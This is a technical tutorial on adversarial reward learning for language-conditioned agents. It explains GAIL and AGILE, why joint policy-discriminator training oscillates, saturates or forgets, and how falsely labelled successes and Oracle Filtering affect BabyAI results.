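# Stabilizing adversarial reward learning for language-conditioned agents

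## How an agent and its reward model learn together from instructions

Adversarial reward learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a character in a simulated world, to follow written instructions when nobody has written a program that checks whether the agent has fulfilled them. It trains two neural networks together. The *policy* takes the instruction and what the agent observes, and outputs the agent's next action. The *discriminator* takes the instruction paired with a state of the world or a stretch of behaviour, and estimates the probability that the pair comes from an expert's examples rather than from the agent. The agent's reward is a simple function of that probability, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) adjusts the policy to increase this reward. Both networks are *instruction-conditioned*, meaning that they receive the instruction as an input, so one pair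 can serve hundreds of tasks.

The idea comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) trained one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the scheme to controlling simulated bodies. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill et al., 2018) added language, in a method called Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples (AGILE).

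Much of the core work on instructions dates from 2018 to 2021, but the wider family of methods is still in use. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, count it among the most influential branches of their field. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies the same loop to a language model, with human answers as the expert examples and the model's own answers as the agent's behavior. In robotics, several groups now take the reward from a vision-language model, a large network pretrained on images and text. Lee and Wagenmaker (2026), in *RoboReward*, train such a model on robot recordings before reinforcement learning starts, while *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) keeps the model frozen and uses it only to verify success. Neither approach has a discriminator that changes while the policy learns, so both avoid the characteristic problem of joint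 training, which often swings back and forth or collapses.

### The check that is hard to write

Bahdanau and colleagues open with the example instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A program that rewards an agent for fulfilling it has to find the red blocks, ignore any blue ones, and accept an L anywhere on the grid, in any orientation. A person can easily see that several different-looking grids satisfy the instruction, but a programmer has to write explicit rules for recognizing them, then write new rules when the next instruction asks for a circle or a snake. For a set of just 36 such instructions, Bahdanau and colleagues counted about 390 million *goal states*, meaning states of the world in which an instruction is fulfilled.

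Programming a reward requires deciding exactly what even plain words mean, such as whether a block in the top right corner is "above" a block in the bottom left. When Bahdanau and colleagues programmed a reward for a simpler set of instructions, they settled on "immediately above", a choice they admit was arbitrary. Such a program also needs the exact position of every block, which is available in a simulator but not in a real room.

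Collecting examples may be much easier than stating the rule. Someone who can't define an L in code can still photograph finished L-shapes or label existing pictures. These expert examples are the *positives*, which the discriminator should score high. The *negatives*, which it should score low, usually come without extra work from the agent's own attempts, because an untrained agent almost never builds an L.

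### GAIL's objective and the best possible discriminator

GAIL itself has no instructions, and its mathematics is easier to see without them. Let x stand for whatever the discriminator receives; in GAIL, x is a state together with the action taken there. Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimated probability of "expert". Training looks for a policy π and a discriminator D that solve

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(x)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(x))] − λH(π)

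E_expert and E_agent are averages over the expert's data and the agent's data. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are, and the weight λ sets how strongly training favours variety. The discriminator's updates raise the first two terms by pushing D towards 1 on expert data and towards 0 on agent data, which is ordinary two-class classification with a cross-entropy loss. The policy affects only the second of these terms. It can lower that term only by bringing the agent into situations where D is high, so its reward is −log(1 − D(x)).

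The formula above labels the expert 1, as does most current code (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The original paper reverses the labels, so D is high for the agent.

Suppose now that the policy stands still for long enough that the discriminator can do as well as possible. At a given x, write e for the density of the expert's data and a for the density of the agent's. That x contributes e log D + a log(1 − D) to the objective. The derivative with respect to D is e/D − a/(1 − D), and it vanishes at

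D* = e / (e + a)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this result for images. D* is 1 where only the expert goes, 0 where only the agent goes, and 1/2 where both go equally often. If the agent matches the expert's distribution exactly, D* is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance.

Putting D* into the reward gives log(1 + e/a). Behaviour three times as common in the expert's data as in the agent's gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. Equally common behaviour gets about 0.69, and behaviour the expert never shows gets zero. Both e and a describe where the data came from, and no term measures whether a task was completed. Because a changes with every policy update, the reward for the same action also changes.

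In theory, the process still ends well. Ho and Ermon show that when the discriminator is at its optimum, the policy (leaving the entropy term aside) minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of states and actions, which is zero only when they coincide. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the image version converges, provided that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that small improvements are made to the generated distribution itself rather than to the weights of a network. Real training meets neither condition. It repeatedly gathers some of the agent's behaviour, adjusts the discriminator a little, and then adjusts the policy a little. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still starts from the need to stabilize this process.

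Santana illustrates one round with made-up scores. The discriminator initially scores the agent's behaviour at 0.3 and the expert's at 0.9. A policy update raises the agent's score to 0.7, and updating the discriminator on the new behaviour then lowers it to 0.5. The policy's only feedback is these scores. In image generation, the discriminator's gradient flows directly back into the network that made the image. Here the gradient can't pass through the environment, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm has to infer which actions led to higher scores.

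### One iteration of AGILE

AGILE keeps this alternation and adds the instruction, written c. With s for a state, an iteration runs as follows.

1. The environment supplies an instruction and a starting state, and the policy acts for a stretch of 15 steps.
2. Every state the agent passes through goes into a replay buffer, paired with the instruction the agent was following. The buffer holds 100,000 such pairs, and the oldest drop out as new ones arrive.
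3. The discriminator trains on a batch of 256 pairs, half of them expert goal states with their instructions and half of them drawn from the buffer.
4. The discriminator scores the agent's new states, the scores become rewards (1 for a score above 0.5, otherwise 0), and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy.

The discriminator's loss in the third step, in its basic form, is the same cross-entropy as before:

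L = E_buffer[−log(1 − D(c, s))] + E_expert[−log D(c, s)]

A positive that the discriminator scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss, while one scored at 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes dominate the gradient. The formula for the best discriminator still holds, but *e* and *a* are now the densities of instruction-state pairs. Because the buffer holds about 3,300 full episodes' worth of states, *a* describes a mix of recent policies, not just the current one.

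Bahdanau and colleagues ran the steps in parallel, with one worker process training the discriminator while the others trained the policy. The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, so a programmed reward can replace the discriminator's without any other change. This allowed them to compare the two rewards directly, and the learned reward performed well on their relation tasks.

GAIL's discriminator takes states and actions as input and learns a single task, whereas AGILE's takes an instruction and a state, without an action. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call expert data "demonstrations" only if they include actions, and "observations" otherwise. AGILE needs less than either term usually implies, because each example can be a single finished state, with no record of how the expert reached it. Bahdanau and colleagues see a further advantage in having the discriminator learn what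 an instruction asks for while the policy learns how to do it. They expected the first kind of knowledge to transfer better to changed circumstances. However, a discriminator that judges one state at a time cannot handle an instruction whose fulfilment depends on what happened earlier.

### Scoring a whole episode

Instructions that can't be judged from the agent's last view alone are common. "Pick up a box in front of you" refers to where the agent stood when it received the instruction, and by the end of the episode the agent has moved. Following "Put the green ball next to the red key" leaves the ball and key side by side, but so does carrying the key to the ball, which is a different instruction.

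Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, therefore used a recurrent network as the discriminator, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. It takes in the instruction and then every observation and action of the episode, and produces one score at the end. The objective is the same except that x is now the whole episode, and the policy receives the reward −log(1 − D) once, at the last step.

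Unlike GAIL, they do not train the discriminator on unfinished episodes or reward the policy at every step. Because −log(1 − D) is never negative, giving it as a reward at every step can encourage an agent simply to prolong the episode. They also tested adding unfinished expert episodes to the positives and unfinished agent episodes to the negatives. Success fell on each of three tasks, from 98.7% to 93.6%, from 98.2% to 95.3% and from 94.9% to 85.0%. They attribute the drop to the first few steps of an expert's episode looking much like those of a failure, which seems plausible, though they did not test it separately.

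Scoring whole episodes requires a way to decide when an episode ends. An environment with a programmed reward stops the episode on success, but without that reward nothing in the environment detects success. Żołna and colleagues therefore let the agent end the episode itself through a special "done" action, which they also appended to every expert demonstration. When they removed the "done" action from their best method, success on the same three tasks dropped from above 99% to 63.8%, 47.3% and 15.9%.

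### Two small worlds

Much of the evidence on instruction-following agents of this kind comes from two simulated grids. One is GridLU (Grid Language Understanding), which Bahdanau and colleagues built for AGILE. Its blocks come in three shapes and three colours, and the agent moves around like a cursor, picking up blocks and dropping them. The main task, GridLU-Relations, asks for spatial relations, such as a red circle above a blue square, and an episode succeeds if it ends in a goal state. A second task, GridLU-Arrangements, asks for arrangements such as L-shapes and snakes. For this task, Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward program and inspected the agent's final states by eye.

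BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is harder in one important respect because the agent sees only the cells in front of it. The platform has 19 levels, a program that checks whether the agent has carried out an instruction, and a hand-written bot that solves every level and can produce any number of expert demonstrations. Three of its single-room levels recur in the adversarial work. In GoToLocal, the agent must go to a named object among distractors ("go to the yellow key"). In PickupLoc, it must pick up an object that the instruction may describe by its position relative to the agent. In PutNextLocal, it must put one object next to another.

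| | GridLU-Relations | BabyAI, the three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 5 by 5 grid | one room of 6 by 6 cells |
| What the agent sees | the whole grid, as a colour image | 7 by 7 cells in front of it |
| Instructions | 990, built from five relations | sentences in a small synthetic subset of English |
| Length of an episode | 30 steps | until "done" or a step limit |
| Expert examples | single goal states | full demonstrations with actions |
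| Input to the discriminator | instruction and one state | instruction and the whole episode |

Both worlds have a programmed reward, except in GridLU-Arrangements. Although the method is meant for cases where no such program exists, the programmed reward is needed to measure how far the learned reward falls short. Having one also means that the expert data are unusually clean, because a generator or a bot made them without human labelling errors.

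### Steps in the environment and expert examples

An agent trained this way needs both experience, counted in steps or episodes in the environment, and expert examples, counted in demonstrations or goal states. A method can need very little of one and a great deal of the other, so the term "sample-efficient" means little unless we know which kind of sample it refers to.

Behavioural cloning trains the policy to copy the expert's actions. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that it needs between 148,500 and 193,200 demonstrations, and no practice, to reach 99% success on BabyAI's GoToLocal level. Reinforcement learning with the programmed reward needs no demonstrations, but it takes between 903,000 and 1,114,000 episodes of practice to reach the same success rate. Adversarial training needs both demonstrations and practice. Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL needed little expert data,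 but about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true reward. This suggests that a learned reward saves the programmer work but doesn't much change how long the agent must practise.

The amount of data needed to learn a task depends on the agent as well as the task. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three small changes to the agent's network and cut the number of episodes that reinforcement learning needed by up to a factor of three, without changing the reward. A comparison between a learned and a programmed reward is therefore fair only if both use the same policy network. The units of data also differ, since a GoToLocal demonstration from the bot has about five steps, each with its action, while a GridLU example is a single image of a completed task. The amount of practice can far exceed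 the number of demonstrations or examples. The agents that Bahdanau and colleagues compared on GridLU-Relations each trained for 500 million steps, equivalent to almost 17 million episodes on a grid of 25 cells.

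## Why joint training oscillates or collapses

When joint training goes wrong, the agent's success rate may swing up and down without settling, or it may fall and never recover. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) show the swings in a simulated humanoid that learns a stylised walk through Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a descendant of GAIL. The policy eventually learns the walk, but its performance fluctuates throughout training and visibly declines at 16 million samples.

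Some of the instability comes from wrong labels, since the discriminator trains on the agent's successes as negatives. But joint training can fail even with perfect labels, for four reasons. The policy and the discriminator can keep adapting to each other without converging. The discriminator can become too accurate to give a useful reward, or it can stop recognizing the agent's old mistakes. Its changes can also leave the policy's predictions of future reward out of date.

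### Cycling

In the simplest game that cycles, one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses a number y to maximize it. Roughly, x is how far the agent's behaviour is from the expert's along one dimension, and y is how steeply the discriminator penalizes deviation in that direction. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive this game from a real image-generation objective by making both networks linear. Its equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the agent matches the expert and the discriminator's slope is zero.

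If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the new values are

x_new = x − ηy
y_new = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. After 100 steps it is 1.64 times its starting value. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the agent reaches the expert's behaviour after about 16 steps, but by then y has risen to about 1.08 and pushes x past zero. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the same overshoot happens on the other side.

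With smaller steps, the players still spiral outward, but more slowly. A thousand steps of size 0.01 add up to the same total and increase the distance from the equilibrium by about 5%. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that with infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. Gidel and colleagues prove that if the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new position, the distance stays bounded but doesn't shrink. The game contains no noise and no labels, so the cycling comes entirely from the way the players update.

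*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives a general test for convergence near an equilibrium. One round of updates there acts like multiplication by a matrix, and if any eigenvalue of that matrix has absolute value above 1, training will generally not converge. In the xy game the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.1i, whose absolute value is again √1.01.

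Gidel and colleagues show that a different update rule can make the toy game converge. Each player first computes where its next step would land, then updates using the gradient at that point. With this rule, 100 steps of size 0.1 shrink the distance to the equilibrium to about 0.61 of its starting value. Averaging all past positions also works when the players take turns, because the average of a closed orbit lies near its centre.

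However, a guarantee that average strategies converge doesn't ensure that the latest policy does. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves that the time-averaged strategies converge in a game between a learned simulator and an adversarial policy, and argues that this rules out cycling. But in the xy game with alternating turns, the averages of x and y converge while their current values keep circling. The paper also attributes cycling in image generation to non-convex losses. Non-convexity can't be the whole explanation, because the xy game is convex in x and concave in y and still cycles.

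### C-GAIL: damping the discriminator

Another way to stop the circling is to pull y back towards zero. If the second player's update becomes y_new = y + 0.1(x − y), the same 100 steps shrink the distance to about a hundredth of its starting value. This idea is called negative feedback in control theory, and *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) applies it to GAIL.

They model training as a pair of differential equations in which the discriminator and the policy change continuously, each following its own gradient. Written with the expert labelled 1 (their paper reverses the labels), the discriminator's equation is

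dD/dt = e/D − a/(1 − D)

where e and a are again the densities of expert and agent data. Training should end with the policy equal to the expert's and D = 1/2 everywhere. At that point e equals a, so the discriminator stops changing, but the policy does not. When D is 1/2 everywhere, all behaviour earns the same reward from the discriminator, and only the entropy term λH(π) still separates one action from another. It pushes the policy towards more variety than the expert shows. Setting λ to zero removes this push, but Luo and colleagues want to keep the entropy term because it helps the agent explore and prevents overfitting.

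This analysis proves that GAIL has no equilibrium exactly at the expert's policy, but it doesn't rule out one nearby, at a slightly more varied policy. It also doesn't fully explain the oscillation, because the xy game has an equilibrium that its players never reach.

To make the problem tractable, Luo and colleagues look only one step ahead and hold the distribution of states fixed, so that each state-action pair evolves separately. They add a *controller* to each equation, a term that steers the system towards a desired state. The discriminator's controller, −k(D − 1/2), pulls every score towards 1/2 like a spring with stiffness k. The policy's controller cancels the remaining push from the entropy term. They prove that, for suitable settings, the two controllers together make the system stable, so training converges to the desired state if it starts close enough.

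The policy's controller can't be used in practice, because computing it requires the expert's probability for each action, which is what the agent is trying to learn. C-GAIL therefore keeps only the discriminator's controller. The discriminator maximizes

E_expert[log D] + E_agent[log(1 − D)] − (k/2) E[(D − 1/2)²]

where the last average covers expert and agent data alike. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step case. It also leaves the entropy push uncorrected, so good results are evidence for damping the discriminator rather than for their account of why GAIL fails to settle.

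Luo and colleagues added the penalty to GAIL-DAC, a version of GAIL with a replay buffer, and trained it on five simulated bodies with four expert demonstrations each. The penalty reduced the range of oscillation in the return (the total programmed reward, used here only for evaluation) by a factor of more than 3 on Walker2d and about 10 on Ant. On Reacher, plain GAIL-DAC kept spiking after it had matched the expert, but the version with the penalty didn't. The table gives the number of updates each version needed to reach 95% of the return, and the final return with its standard deviation across runs.

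| Task | Updates, GAIL-DAC | Updates, with penalty | Return, GAIL-DAC | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.13 million | 0.08 million | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
| Hopper | 0.51 million | 0.06 million | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 0.02 million | 0.01 million | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ant | 0.92 million | 0.34 million | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker2d | 0.43 million | 0.41 million | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

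The speedup varies greatly between tasks, and Luo and colleagues report it inconsistently. In the text, they give it as 5 times on Hopper and 2 times on Half-Cheetah, but the figures in the table give about 8.5 and 1.6. Training on Walker2d was barely faster. The drop in variation between runs is more consistent, and it is very large on Ant.

The penalty also raised the average score in four of five Atari games, although in Pong the agent still scored about 0, while the expert scored 21. When added to DiffAIL, a newer method whose agents had outscored the expert on Half-Cheetah and Ant, the penalty lowered the return on both tasks but again reduced the variation. None of these tests involved language, and each agent learned a single task, so the tests don't show whether one stiffness k would suit hundreds of instructions at once.

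### Saturation

Early in training, the agent's behaviour hardly overlaps with the expert's. The best possible discriminator then scores every attempt at zero, so an attempt that nearly succeeded gets no more reward than one that failed completely. This problem is called *saturation*. A slightly imperfect discriminator barely helps, because scores of 0.001 and 0.01 give rewards of about 0.001 and 0.01, whereas scores of 0.3 and 0.5 would give about 0.36 and 0.69.

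An agent can't learn from rewards that are all equal. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed. If every attempt earns the same reward r, the expected update is r times the average gradient of log π. That average equals the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities. Because the sum is always 1, the expected update is zero and only sampling noise moves the policy.

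Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, had this problem when training single policies to imitate several skills, such as running forwards, running backwards and jumping. They report that the first sign of unstable training is high discriminator accuracy. The reward goes flat, the policy's gradient vanishes, and in the extreme case all of the agent's samples receive the same reward. Someone watching only the discriminator's loss could easily mistake this for success, because high accuracy is the goal in ordinary classification. Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs helped them most, and they reduced the noise as the policy improved. They offer this as practical advice, again from work without language.

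Later work supports them. Diwan and colleagues cite a theorem that whenever the two sets of data don't overlap, some discriminator separates them perfectly and is flat on both. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that an overly powerful discriminator hindered IQ-MPC, an adversarial method that also failed to maintain expert-level performance during long training. Both teams propose replacements for adversarial training, so they have some interest in showing its failures.

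C-GAIL's penalty does little about saturation. In states that only the agent visits, the ideal discriminator still gives a score of zero for any k up to 2. With k = 10, the largest value Luo and colleagues tried, the score rises to about 0.35 and the reward to 0.43, but every attempt still gets the same reward.

Using log D as the reward would spread out the low scores, because 0.001 and 0.01 become −6.9 and −4.6, but it would also turn tiny errors in the discriminator into large differences in reward. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, researchers trying to stabilize training have mostly worked on the discriminator and paid less attention to how its scores are converted into rewards.

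A weak discriminator also causes problems. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per policy update can leave the discriminator under-trained, with a noisy reward that the policy learns to exploit. Even a well-trained discriminator becomes uninformative once the policy is nearly as good as the expert. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, observed this in a language model that learned to reason from expert answers. Their discriminator, which they call a critic, labelled each answer as the expert's or the model's, and the model earned a reward whenever the critic labelled its answer as the expert's. When the two kinds of answer were equally good, the critic could do no better than chance, so the reward was effectively random. They changed the critic to compare an expert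 answer with a model answer and allowed it to declare a tie. Without the comparison, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 36.9%.

### Forgetting

As the policy improves, its old mistakes disappear from its recent behaviour. A discriminator trained only on recent behaviour then has no examples of them, positive or negative. For these mistakes, e and a are both zero, so D* is undefined and the score depends on how the network generalizes. Diwan and colleagues make the more general point that the discriminator learns to separate the expert from the current policy, not from all non-expert behaviour.

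Suppose an agent is told to fetch a key but stands facing a wall, until low rewards from the discriminator train it to stop. Thousands of updates later, the discriminator's score for facing the wall may have drifted upwards, because the training data no longer contains examples that would keep it low. If the agent faces the wall again by chance, it earns a good reward and relearns the behavior. The discriminator's score then has to fall again before the agent stops, which produces a slower kind of cycling.

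Cai and colleagues measured the effect of forgetting by removing the stored answers that their critic normally trains on alongside new ones. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the lowest of the five variants that each lacked one component. A model trained to copy the expert answers, without adversarial training, reached 35.7%, so forgetting eliminated the method's advantage. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 2 percentage points, which makes the drop fairly convincing but the ranking of the five variants much less so.

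### A moving reward and stale values

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms also learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total reward that will follow from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. This estimate is learned from past rewards, so it becomes inaccurate when the reward changes. For example, behaviour that is three times as common in the expert's data as in the agent's earns about 1.39 per step. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a long run of this behaviour has a value of about 139. Once the agent has improved enough to behave this way as often as the expert, the reward falls to 0.69 and the true value to 69, half the old estimate.

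Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this is hard to correct. The algorithm they study fits each value estimate to the current reward plus its own estimate for a later state. When the reward is learned rather than programmed, both parts of that target change during training instead of only the later estimate, and errors in the reward add up over all the future steps the value estimate covers.

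Blondé and colleagues tested two standard remedies for rewards that change in size, using simulated control tasks. One rescales returns by their running average and spread, and the other, Pop-Art, rescales the value network's output as its targets change. Neither improved on the basic method, and both did significantly worse on Hopper and Walker2d. The researchers think the running statistics were full of obsolete rewards, which slowed a value estimate that needed to change quickly. Their own system avoids part of the problem by storing past behaviour without its reward and scoring it with the latest discriminator each time it is used.

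The reward can keep changing even when the policy is fixed. Diwan and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk with AMP, froze its policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the frozen policy still varied widely, though less when it was frozen later. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) likewise attributes unstable training partly to the lack of control over how much the reward changes in each update.

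However, a fixed reward isn't automatically more reliable. NEAR, Diwan and colleagues' method, learns its reward functions before reinforcement learning starts, then keeps them fixed. On six motions, with five training runs each, AMP had the lower average error in copying the expert's poses on four, and its error varied less between runs on five. AMP's discriminator had a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply its scores can change, so the comparison is weaker evidence about changing rewards without such a limit.

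### What instructions add

The experiments on cycling, saturation, forgetting and stale values used either agents without language or language models that answer questions, so how these problems combine when one discriminator is used for many instructions is mostly inferred from the discriminator's loss.

An instruction-conditioned discriminator can ignore the instruction. In the GridLU task with 36 arrangements, for example, the agent's grids early in training are scattered blocks while the expert's are neat shapes, so a discriminator can classify nearly every instruction-grid pair correctly from the grid alone. It then rewards any grid that resembles the expert's, and an agent told to build a circle earns as much for building an L.

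Suppose the policy responds by building an L every time. If all 36 instructions are equally common and each has its own shape, an L makes up all of the agent's grids but only 1 in 36 of the expert's. A discriminator that looks only at the grid lowers the L's score to 1/37, even for the one instruction that asks for an L. The policy then has to switch to another shape, whose score drops in the same way, so the agent cycles through tasks instead of learning to tell them apart. Using the instruction helps the discriminator much only once the agent builds all the shapes but for the wrong instructions. Adding the expert's grids paired with wrong instructions as extra negatives makes the instruction useful from the start.

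Hausman and colleagues faced a related problem when training a policy to perform several skills. The policy received a code for the skill it should perform, but the discriminator did not. They therefore trained another network to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and rewarded the policy for making the code easy to guess. If that network's loss was high or rising, the policy was performing the same skill regardless of the code.

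Sharing a discriminator across instructions also leaves little training data for each one. AGILE's buffer of 100,000 pairs holds only about 100 states for each of the 990 instructions in GridLU-Relations, or a little over three full episodes. What the discriminator retains about old mistakes on one instruction therefore depends heavily on what it learns from the others. Updates for one instruction can also change the rewards for another that the agent hasn't attempted in the meantime.

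The agent also learns some instructions faster than others. "Go to the yellow key" is much easier than "put the green ball next to the red key", so the agent may match the expert on the first while failing completely at the second. The discriminator is then saturated on the hard instruction and close to guessing on the easy one. If it classifies 100% of the pairs correctly for half of the instructions and 50% for the rest, its overall accuracy is 75%. That looks healthy, so the warning sign that Hausman and colleagues describe doesn't appear. Detecting the problem requires measuring accuracy separately for each instruction.

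The loss makes this imbalance worse. Pairs that the discriminator already classifies correctly and confidently add almost nothing to the loss, so most of the discriminator's gradient comes from easy instructions, where the agent already acts like the expert and many of the agent's examples labeled negative are actually successes.

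## When successful attempts are labelled as failures

Adversarial training labels each example by its source, so everything the agent does is a negative, whether or not it fulfils the instruction. As the policy improves, more of these negatives are *false negatives*, goal states that the discriminator should score high. Bahdanau and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent's successes enter the buffer as negatives, the discriminator becomes less accurate, and its worse rewards degrade the policy.

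When the discriminator classifies individual states, the share of false negatives depends on how quickly the agent succeeds as well as how often. AGILE rewards the agent for every step it spends in a goal state, so a good policy reaches one early and stays there. In GridLU-Relations, where an episode has 30 steps, if an agent reaches a goal state in 9 steps and stays for the other 21, 70% of the states it adds to the buffer are goal states. When the discriminator classifies whole episodes, as in the BabyAI experiments, the share equals the agent's success rate.

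The wrong labels also have a large effect on the loss. Suppose the discriminator correctly scores a finished task at 0.95. That state adds about 0.05 to the loss if it came from the expert, but about 3.0 if it came from the agent. The higher the discriminator scores an agent's successful attempt, the more strongly training pushes that score down.

### The ideal discriminator's score for a success

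The formula D* = e/(e + a) shows how far the score can fall. Suppose that a share p of the buffered states for one instruction are goal states, and that the agent reaches the various goal states in the same proportions as the expert's examples. At each goal state, a is then p times e, so

D* = e / (e + pe) = 1 / (1 + p)

The score is 1 when the agent never succeeds, 0.59 when p = 0.7, and 0.5 when every buffered state is a goal state. Failures still score zero. AGILE gives a reward for any score above 0.5, so it would still reward the successes at p = 0.7. However, the margin above that threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and a small error in the network could push the score below it. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), a success would earn about 2.4 at p = 0.1 and only 0.89 at p = 0.7.

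The agent has little reason to match the expert's proportions, though. If an instruction has four equally common goal arrangements, the agent may learn to build just one of them, because one is enough. The expert's density at that arrangement is 0.25 and the agent's is 0.7, which gives

D* = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.7) = 0.26

The agent has done what the instruction asked, but the score is below AGILE's threshold, so it earns no more than a failure would. The other three arrangements score 1, but if the policy switches to one of those, the buffer gradually fills with the new arrangement and its score falls too. In this example, an arrangement stops earning reward once it makes up more than a quarter of the buffer, so even a mediocre policy that mostly produces one arrangement would lose its reward. At p = 0.7, the agent would be rewarded for every success only if it spread its successes over at least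 three of the four arrangements, with each making up less than a quarter of the buffer, even though the instruction doesn't require this variety.

This calculation assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum separately at every state, but a real network gives similar states similar scores and lags behind the policy. A network that has learned what an L looks like can't easily lower its score for one L without lowering it for others. This partly protects the arrangement the agent builds most often, but wrong labels on one arrangement can also lower the scores of the rest.

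### Source labels and success labels

The labels are correct by GAIL's standard, since its discriminator is supposed to tell the agent from the expert, and a score of 1/2 everywhere means training has finished. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) object that people who provide demonstrations usually want the agent to complete the task rather than copy the demonstrator. They therefore treat the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. The objection is especially strong for instructions, because someone who asks for an L normally doesn't care where on the grid it is.

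In practice, the discriminator may not settle at 1/2. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) point out in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that early in training it can separate the two sources by features that matter to the task or by features that don't. As the agent improves, the relevant features no longer distinguish the two sources, and the discriminator comes to rely on the irrelevant ones. Some of these, such as the starting position of objects or the overall brightness of the image, are outside the agent's control. A reward based on them doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can't learn anything from it.

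### Oracle Filtering

Żołna and colleagues measured the damage from the false negatives by using BabyAI's programmed reward to remove every successful episode from the discriminator's negatives, a method they call *Oracle Filtering*. The policy still receives only the discriminator's reward. The method requires the programmed reward that adversarial training is meant to replace, so it is only a diagnostic tool.

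They compared filtered and unfiltered training on GoToLocal, PickupLoc and PutNextLocal, using three sets of demonstrations for each level. The largest set had just enough demonstrations for behavioural cloning to reach 99% success, and the other two were 8 and 64 times smaller. They trained each configuration with 3 random seeds and tested the agent on 500 episodes after every 100 updates. Training stopped after ten evaluations at 99% or after 48 hours. The table gives the average success rates, in percent.

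| Level | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial, unfiltered | Adversarial, Oracle Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | about 2,000 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 |
| | about 15,600 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 |
| | 125,000 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| PickupLoc | about 5,500 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 |
| | about 44,000 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 |
| | 354,000 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| PutNextLocal | about 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 |
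| | about 31,000 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 |
| | 250,000 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 |

Filtering helps in all nine comparisons, and with the smallest sets it adds 38 to 47 percentage points. Three seeds are few, but Żołna and colleagues report that variances between seeds were almost always below 0.2% on the solved tasks, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Without filtering, adversarial training with the smallest sets did worse than behavioural cloning on two levels and no better on the third, even though it also let the agent practise.

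The gain shrinks quickly as demonstrations are added. On GoToLocal it falls from 47.2 points to 12.9 and then to 1.0, and the other two levels follow the same pattern. The idealized calculation doesn't predict this, because D* depends on the proportions in the data and not on the number of examples. Overfitting is a likely explanation, since a network can memorize peculiarities of 2,000 demonstrations much more easily than those of 125,000, and then reject a successful episode for lacking them. The demonstrations came from a hand-written bot, whose habits may be unusually easy to recognize, so the size of the effect could differ with human demonstrations.

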